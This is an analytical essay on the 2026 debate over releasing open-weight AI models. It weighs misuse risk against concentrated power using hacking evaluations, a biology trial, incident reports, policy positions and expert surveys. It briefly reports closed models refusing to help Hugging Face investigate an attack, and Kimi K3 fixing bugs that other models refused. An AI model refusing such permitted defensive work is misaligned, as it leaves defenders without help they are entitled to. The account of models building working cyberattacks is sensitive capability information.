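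These tests are a reason to raise dm, the added risk of misuse, for cyberattacks. They don't show by how much, because they took place in sealed environments and nobody counted real attacks. Running the full GLM-5.3 also takes expensive hardware, which would deter some criminals more than it would deter a foreign intelligence agency.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The signatories of the July letter think defenders need models as good as the attackers' models, while Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers. Mowshowitz sides with Amodei and calls the signatories' claim false. They disagree about the offence-defence balance, which is whether wider access to a capability helps attackers or defenders more. The answer may differ between software and biology.

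A software company that finds a flaw can fix it once and send the fix to every customer. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before similar models became public. This helps the defenders' case, but it resulted from giving the model to selected defenders first. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, the defenders would have had the same tool without the head start.

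Finding a flaw also doesn't repair every computer. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, public information about two known flaws, one of them a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome. The model combined them into a working attack. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of model work and $20.40. Anyone who hasn't installed the update could be vulnerable to an attack like this.

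The number of computers exposed to an attack depends heavily on how quickly criminals can build it. Suppose a million computers have a flaw, and half of the unprotected ones install the repair each week. If criminals need four weeks to build an attack, about 62,500 computers are still exposed when it is ready, compared with more than 900,000 if they need one day. Giving defenders the same model helps them write the repair sooner, but it doesn't make millions of people install it.

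The signatories discuss only cyberattacks, and repairs are much slower in biology, as Amodei argued about vaccines. Their argument could therefore hold for software even if Amodei is right about viruses.

If so, even the claim that openness reduces misuse depends on ranking harms by severity. Suppose publishing a model prevents a hundred serious cyberattacks but adds a small chance of a pandemic. Whether misuse has gone up or down then depends on how bad a pandemic is compared with a hundred cyberattacks. Advocates can avoid that comparison only if open models help defenders against both threats.

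The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with biology is a randomized trial published in February 2026. In it, 153 novices attempted tasks in a real laboratory, some with AI models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many people completed the whole series of tasks. Because the comparison was with internet access, the trial tested marginal risk.

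The result is reassuring about the models of 2025, but a trial of this size can easily miss a moderate effect. If 5% of people would succeed without AI and 10% with it, a trial with about 76 people in each group would usually fail to detect the difference. The trial also doesn't show how much a model from late 2026 would help, or how much any model would help someone who already has laboratory training. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss don't show this either, because they measured the model's own capabilities rather than how much it helped people.

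The hacking tests therefore can't settle the dispute about biology. AISI says its results apply only to cyber capabilities, and the gap for making viruses might be much longer or shorter than the four-month gap in hacking.

### What happened at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that GLM-5.2 helped the company investigate the July attack after closed models refused. Its staff ran the model on their own computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, and finished in hours what would normally take days.

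That disclosure didn't name the closed models, but Fortune (2026) later reported, based on a second account from Hugging Face, that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that the incident happened during one of its model evaluations.

GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face's staff find out which passwords and machines the attacker had reached, so that they knew what to replace. It didn't stop the attack or discover it. A separate system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, had already detected the break-in. Hugging Face doesn't say whether that system used an open model.

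Running the model privately also kept the stolen passwords and the attacker's commands on Hugging Face's own machines. A closed provider could verify the defenders' identities and relax its safeguards for them, but Hugging Face would still have to send out its secrets and get approval quickly, perhaps in the middle of a weekend. The incident therefore supports having a capable open model available, though perhaps not the most capable one possible.

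Willison goes further and calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. His point about access is reasonable, but one incident can't show how often open models help defenders or whether they help attackers even more. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards also let it help build cyberattacks.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports a similar claim by David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, that Kimi K3 repaired 15 serious security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. The claim comes from one developer, so it adds another example but doesn't show how often this happens. Based on its own experience, Hugging Face advises defenders to have a model ready on their own computers, but says this is not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

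### Whether open models make people less dependent

The clearest test of the advocates' claim about power came in June 2026, when a US directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the directive. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* describes new doubts about the reliability of American AI and an opening for Chinese competitors.

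GLM-5.2 was a usable alternative to Fable 5 for many purposes, but not a full replacement. CAISI judged it similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was about six months old. The difference may have been smaller for security work. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about equal to leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. A customer who had built a business on Fable 5 could have kept it running on a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2, which was somewhat worse but which no government could have switched off.

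The customer could also have used another closed model, since the directive named only two. The evidence for open weights would be stronger if every leading American provider had blocked foreign users at the same time. The interruption was temporary, and Hugging Face was able to try a Fable model again in July. News reports about an opening for Z.ai don't include the number of customers who moved.

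Anthropic's earlier dispute with the US Department of War is harder for advocates to use. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It could refuse because it controlled the weights. If Claude had been open-weight, the department could have run it without anyone's permission. Someone who fears government tyranny might therefore prefer closed models, as long as the company is willing to refuse and strong enough to survive the consequences, while someone who fears the company would see the same control as the problem.

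Governments can use open models for repression as well. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes cases of people misusing AI for surveillance and weapons development, and simulated tests of similar tasks. The open models it tested were generally behind the best closed ones but often still capable enough to cause concern. Anthropic is an interested party here, as it was in the GLM-5.3 report, but the findings are still a reason to doubt that open weights always weaken the powerful.

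It is hard to say how concentrated the market was. SiliconANGLE reports that Sacks, in the same post about Kimi K3's bug repairs, called the leading closed labs "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue". This is an assertion from a participant in the argument, and even an exact revenue figure would miss much of the use of AI models, because people who download a model and run it privately pay the developer nothing. Two companies could earn nearly all the money while millions of people used free alternatives. Usage on OpenRouter, where Chinese models led in October, already looks quite different from a duopoly.

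Market share is also a poor measure of the risk of tyranny. A government with one secret model and a loyal army could have no market share and still be far more dangerous than an ordinary monopolist that has 90% of the market and charges too much.

### Which probabilities the evidence changes

The hacking tests are the strongest evidence that release adds to misuse risk. Anyone who reasonably assumed before GLM-5.3 that open models would stay well behind Mythos at building attacks should now expect more serious cyberattacks. The biology trial supports a low estimate for attacks by novices using models like those of mid-2025, but not for attacks using much stronger models.

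The June withdrawal should make people more confident that open models reduce dependence on a supplier or a foreign government. It is much weaker evidence that they prevent a seizure of power, a claim nobody has tested. The Hugging Face investigation is some evidence that open models help defenders, and might slightly lower the expected damage from cyberattacks.

This evidence is too limited to show that either policy reduces both harms. Advocates of open release lack evidence that defenders gain more than attackers, especially in biology. Mowshowitz lacks evidence about how often a disaster would lead to lasting repression, and doesn't estimate how much power restriction would leave with a few labs. Someone who accepted all these results would still have to decide how much misuse risk to tolerate for a smaller chance of tyranny.

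No one could make that decision from these studies, because none measures severity. AISI counted completed tasks and steps, Anthropic counted working attacks, and the biologists counted successful experiments. A better test might show that a model doubles the chance of a pandemic, but it wouldn't show whether the pandemic would be worse than a dictatorship.

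## Whether changing the ranking would change the policy

Someone who can't decide whether a pandemic would be worse than a dictatorship may still be able to choose a release policy, because some arguments support the same policy either way. A reader can identify these arguments with a substitution test, by reversing the writer's ranking of the two harms, keeping the writer's beliefs about what release would do, and checking whether the recommendation still follows.

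The table compares six writers or texts from the four camps:

| Writer or text | Harm put first | Stated or inferred? | Whom they fear | Assumed effect of release | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun (advocate) | Concentrated control | Stated, but may mean "likelier" | A few AI companies | Hardly any more misuse; less concentration | Keep developers free to publish |
| Industry letter (advocates) | None | Undetermined | A few model providers | Less misuse, because defenders gain; less concentration | No early restrictions |
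| Amodei (frontier lab) | Authoritarian dominance | Stated, but may mean "likelier" | Chinese Communist Party | Perhaps more misuse; no change in authoritarian power | Test all capable models, no ban |
| Buterin (d/acc) | Permanent tyranny, ahead of a pandemic | Suggested by his reasoning, not stated | Any small group that could never lose power | Depends on the defences available | Build defences first |
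| Alexander (safety) | AI takeover | Stated, but by how much warning people would get | AI itself, then criminals | More misuse, with warnings; less corporate power | Wait, and don't campaign for a ban |
| Davidson and colleagues (safety) | Coups, alongside AI takeover | Stated, but not compared with misuse | Political leaders, generals and company executives | Less exclusive access; more misuse of dangerous skills | Share dangerous capabilities among several bodies |

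None of the six writers says outright whether tyranny or a misuse catastrophe would be worse. The test therefore requires assuming a severity ranking for each writer and then reversing it.

### Reversing the ranking

Take a person who thinks tyranny is three times as bad as a misuse catastrophe. Reversing the ranking makes the catastrophe three times as bad as tyranny, so the severity ratio falls from 3 to one-third. Since release is the better policy only when this ratio is above the break-even ratio, the recommendation changes only if the break-even ratio lies between one-third and 3. Here are three cases with invented probabilities and no ordinary benefits:

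| Misuse risk added by release | Tyranny risk removed | Break-even ratio | If tyranny is three times as bad | If misuse is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 0.2 points | 1 | Release | Restrict |
| 0.02 points | 0.2 points | 0.1 | Release | Release |
| 0.2 points | 0.02 points | 10 | Restrict | Restrict |

The recommendation reverses only in the first case, where release changes both risks by the same amount. In the other two, release affects one risk so much more than the other that a threefold difference in severity doesn't outweigh it. Reversing a more extreme ranking, such as one that treats tyranny as 20 times as bad as the other risk, would change the recommendation in all three cases.

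LeCun's argument resembles the second case, because he seems to consider serious misuse of open models very unlikely. If he decided that a pandemic would be three times as bad as corporate control of information, he could still defend open models. But many people would consider a pandemic that killed millions far more than ten times as bad as a few companies shaping what everyone reads. Given the numbers in the example, they should favor restricting the model. LeCun's conclusion avoids this objection only if the added risk of misuse is even smaller than in the example.

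Changing how Amodei ranks the two risks wouldn't change his position on release, because he thinks open weights don't affect the authoritarian power he fears most. But the ranking could matter in negotiations with China. In Anthropic's July post, he writes that testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. If Beijing offered to test its models in exchange for the advanced chips that Amodei wants to deny it, someone who mainly feared Chinese domination would probably refuse, while someone who mainly feared a pandemic might accept.

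Changing the ranking would change part of Buterin's position. The defences he favours are worth building under either ranking, but whether to publish a dangerous model before they are ready could depend on the ranking, as in the earlier example with a two-year wait. He would also have less reason to object to checking users' credentials if he thought misuse was the worse harm.

Alexander's advice to wait depends on how much warning people will get, so he could decide that a pandemic would be worse than an AI takeover and still give the same advice. He also predicts in Astral Codex Ten that fighting supporters of open weights would "burn 100% of our political capital" and still fail. If he is right, such a campaign would prevent no deaths, however terrible the pandemic. He would have more reason to campaign if he thought that it could succeed and that the first attack might be catastrophic.

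The test shows whether an argument needs the ranking when factual beliefs are held fixed, so it can miss the ranking's influence on those beliefs. A person who dreads tyranny may more readily believe that terrorists are incompetent, and a person who dreads pandemics may more readily believe that open models will help terrorists. Their rankings would then affect their policies by affecting which factual claims they accept.

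### Fear of different tyrants

People who consider tyranny the worst outcome can still disagree about release. Carla, Dev and Emma agree that any tyranny would be five times as bad as a misuse catastrophe, and that publishing a particular model would add 0.2 percentage points to the chance of such a catastrophe.

- Carla fears AI companies. She thinks publishing would lower the chance that one seizes power by 0.1 points. Tyranny is five times as bad, so this is worth as much as removing 0.5 points of misuse risk, and she would publish.
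- Dev fears a foreign army with its own models. Publishing wouldn't affect that army's chances, so he would restrict the model.
- Emma fears that free models will bankrupt private labs and leave AI in the hands of her own government. She thinks publishing makes tyranny more likely, so she would restrict the model even if nobody could misuse it.

Carla reasons roughly as LeCun does, and Emma as Dean Ball does. Dev shares Amodei's view that publishing doesn't affect the tyranny he fears most, although Amodei would use tests to decide whether the model was safe to release.

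People who fear the same government can still disagree about open-weight release. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that shortly after Washington's June directive to Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6. Someone who distrusts Washington could conclude that closed models give officials too much control. Ball would worry more about the control officials would have if the private labs went out of business.

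People who fear corporate power don't always support open weights. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* points out that anyone who runs AI on a large scale still depends on a few suppliers, led by Nvidia for chips and by Amazon, Microsoft and Google for cloud computing. All four signed the industry letter. If the companies that own the computers are the ones to fear, publishing a model's weights does little to reduce their power and may bring them more customers.

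### Different reasons to oppose a ban

Alexander, Amodei and the industry signatories all decline to seek a ban on open weights, but for different reasons. Alexander expects a warning first, Amodei thinks the ban under discussion would miss the real threats, and the signatories think open models help defenders and competition.

One can also oppose a ban without ranking the harms. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* argues that the law should treat technologies even-handedly and regulate what people do with them. It asks, for instance, how a ban on Chinese models would apply to one that an American start-up had improved.

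This agreement might end after the first deadly attack in which AI clearly helped. Alexander expects a ban at that point and has no plan to resist it. The signatories, who accept protections against demonstrated harms, could argue for something narrower. Amodei could say that mandatory testing might have prevented the attack.

In a survey from May and June 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The question covered both closed and open models.

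### Commercial interest

A company's position on open weights may depend more on money than on which catastrophe its executives fear. The journalist Shepard (2026) notes that open weights could increase Nvidia's chip sales by spreading AI around the world. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, suggests that Nvidia would also be safer in a market with many small developers, because none of them could afford to design its own chips. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* says that Meta's Llama models undercut closed competitors without hurting Meta's advertising business.

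Anthropic has more to lose from open models. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that the company told investors "substantially all of our revenue" came from its AI tools. On Vercel, a platform for developers, open models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money customers spent on AI there, so it has a strong financial reason to want free competitors restricted.

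Commercial interest explains most of the signatures on the industry letter, but OpenAI's and Google's are harder to explain this way. Before either had signed, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed within days. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, this left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three depend on.

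Commercial interest could also explain those signatures. Signing committed OpenAI to nothing, and Google sells access to open models through its services, as The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out. But if commercial interest can explain one closed lab's decision to sign and another's refusal equally well, neither decision is much evidence that it was the real reason.

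The companies may also have said different things in private than in public. The Decoder relays a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were lobbying the government to restrict Chinese open models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. The report and his statement could both be true if the companies lobbied for narrower measures, such as action against distillation.

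Amodei opposes a ban on American companies using Chinese models, even though he concedes it would protect American AI companies from competition. That is some evidence that he isn't simply defending Anthropic's revenue. But according to the commentary in Hindustan Times, the measures he does support, including chip controls and mandatory testing, favour companies that already own a lot of computing power.

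The best evidence of conviction would be a company sticking to its position when that costs it money:

- Nvidia could keep promoting open models even if most people ran them on a competitor's chips.
- Amazon, Microsoft and Google could support a public data centre that let researchers stop renting computers from them.
- Meta could publish its models consistently. Dawn described it as having stepped back from openness shortly before it signed the letter.
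- Anthropic could defend a competitor's right to publish a powerful model that had passed the tests Amodei wants.

Anthropic's older models offer another test. TechCentral.ie reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so publishing the weights of a two-year-old model would cost it little in direct sales. If Anthropic still refused, fear of misuse would be a more plausible explanation than protecting that revenue. But the company might also worry that the weights would reveal useful methods to competitors.

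Anthropic also warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Accepting slower progress for the sake of safety would be a serious commitment. But companies have legal reasons to list everything that might go wrong in a prospectus, so the warning alone is weak evidence that Anthropic has made one.

A company's financial motive for making a claim doesn't make the claim any less likely to be true. Nvidia may be right that open models help defenders, and Anthropic may be right that they help people make viruses. Artzi lists financial interests on every side, including his own as an academic who relies on open models, and discloses that he works for Google DeepMind. He still thinks the security concerns are "not invalid". He compares an open model to a pistol left on a table and a closed model to a pistol locked in a cabinet. A burglar could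 break into the cabinet, but the lock still helps.

A company's motive matters more when readers have to trust its own evidence. Anyone can check whether a letter's argument makes sense, but few people can repeat Anthropic's tests of a model's biological skills. If an outside laboratory got the same result, there would be much less reason for suspicion.

Commercial interest also makes it harder to infer a company's ranking from its policy. Suppose 95% of chip companies that consider tyranny the worse harm would sign a letter supporting open weights, and 90% of those that consider misuse worse would also sign because it is good for business. If we initially thought a company had a 50% chance of ranking tyranny higher, learning that it had signed would raise that probability to only about 51%.

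### What surveys say about concern

Anonymous surveys avoid some of these problems because respondents don't have to defend an employer's public position, so the results might be a check on the rankings inferred from public arguments.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers on how much concern various scenarios deserved, including authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations and dangerous groups using it to make powerful tools. More than half thought that six of the scenarios, including authoritarian control, deserved substantial or extreme concern.

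These answers can't be converted into a severity ranking, because concern depends on probability as well as severity. A researcher who thinks tyranny would be ten times as bad as an engineered pandemic, but one-tenth as likely, might be equally concerned about both.

Only 15% of the researchers invited to the survey took part, and about 10% of those who did had thought extensively about the social effects of AI that surpasses humans. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that the low response rate had distorted the results and found no large effect. They worry more about wording, citing another study in which ordinary college graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk that differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, according to its *FAQ*, but a new round of answers about "concern" would still mix severity with probability.

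A newer study seems at first to separate the two. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 experts in late 2025. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause harm at five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, by 2030. They also saw each other's reasons and could revise their answers. Two of the risks correspond roughly to misuse and centralization:

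| Measure | Weapons and cyberattacks | Power centralization |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity, out of 5 | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 with no new precautions | 21.0% | 18.0% |
| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 with practical precautions | 12% | 11% |
| Experts who chose it as one of their top three concerns | 26.8% | 23.5% |

The two risks look almost equal, and the small difference in the chance of catastrophe could easily be noise, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily. But the average severity also depends on probability, because it weights each of the five levels by how likely the experts thought it was. The power centralization category also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, a much milder problem than dictatorship.

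Saeri and colleagues, not the experts, decided which outcomes counted as equally severe. Their top level included both the deaths of more than a million people and "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". They acknowledge in a footnote that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. It would then be a hundred times as bad as the million deaths on the same level, and the three-point difference in probability would hardly matter by comparison.

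The Forecasting Research Institute asked about mass death and authoritarian government in separate questions. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 5% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period by 2050. Under the same assumption, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of eight large democracies, including the United States and India, would become authoritarian by 2040.

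Those forecasts suggest that the political outcome is about five times as likely, even with ten fewer years for it to happen. That doesn't mean the experts consider it worse, or even that they worry about it more. An authoritarian government may also fall after a few years, so the political forecast isn't a probability of permanent tyranny. The forecast of mass death covers any AI-related catastrophe on that scale, not only misuse. The experts also didn't estimate how publishing a model would change either probability, so neither number can go directly into the break-even formula.

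To measure severity, a survey would have to remove probability from the question. It could ask people to choose between two outcomes that are certain to happen, such as a pandemic that kills one million people and a worldwide dictatorship that lasts a century. Researchers could then raise the number of deaths until each person considered the two outcomes equally bad. If someone reached that point at 50 million deaths, and thought 50 million deaths were 50 times as bad as one million, their severity ratio for the original pair would be 50.
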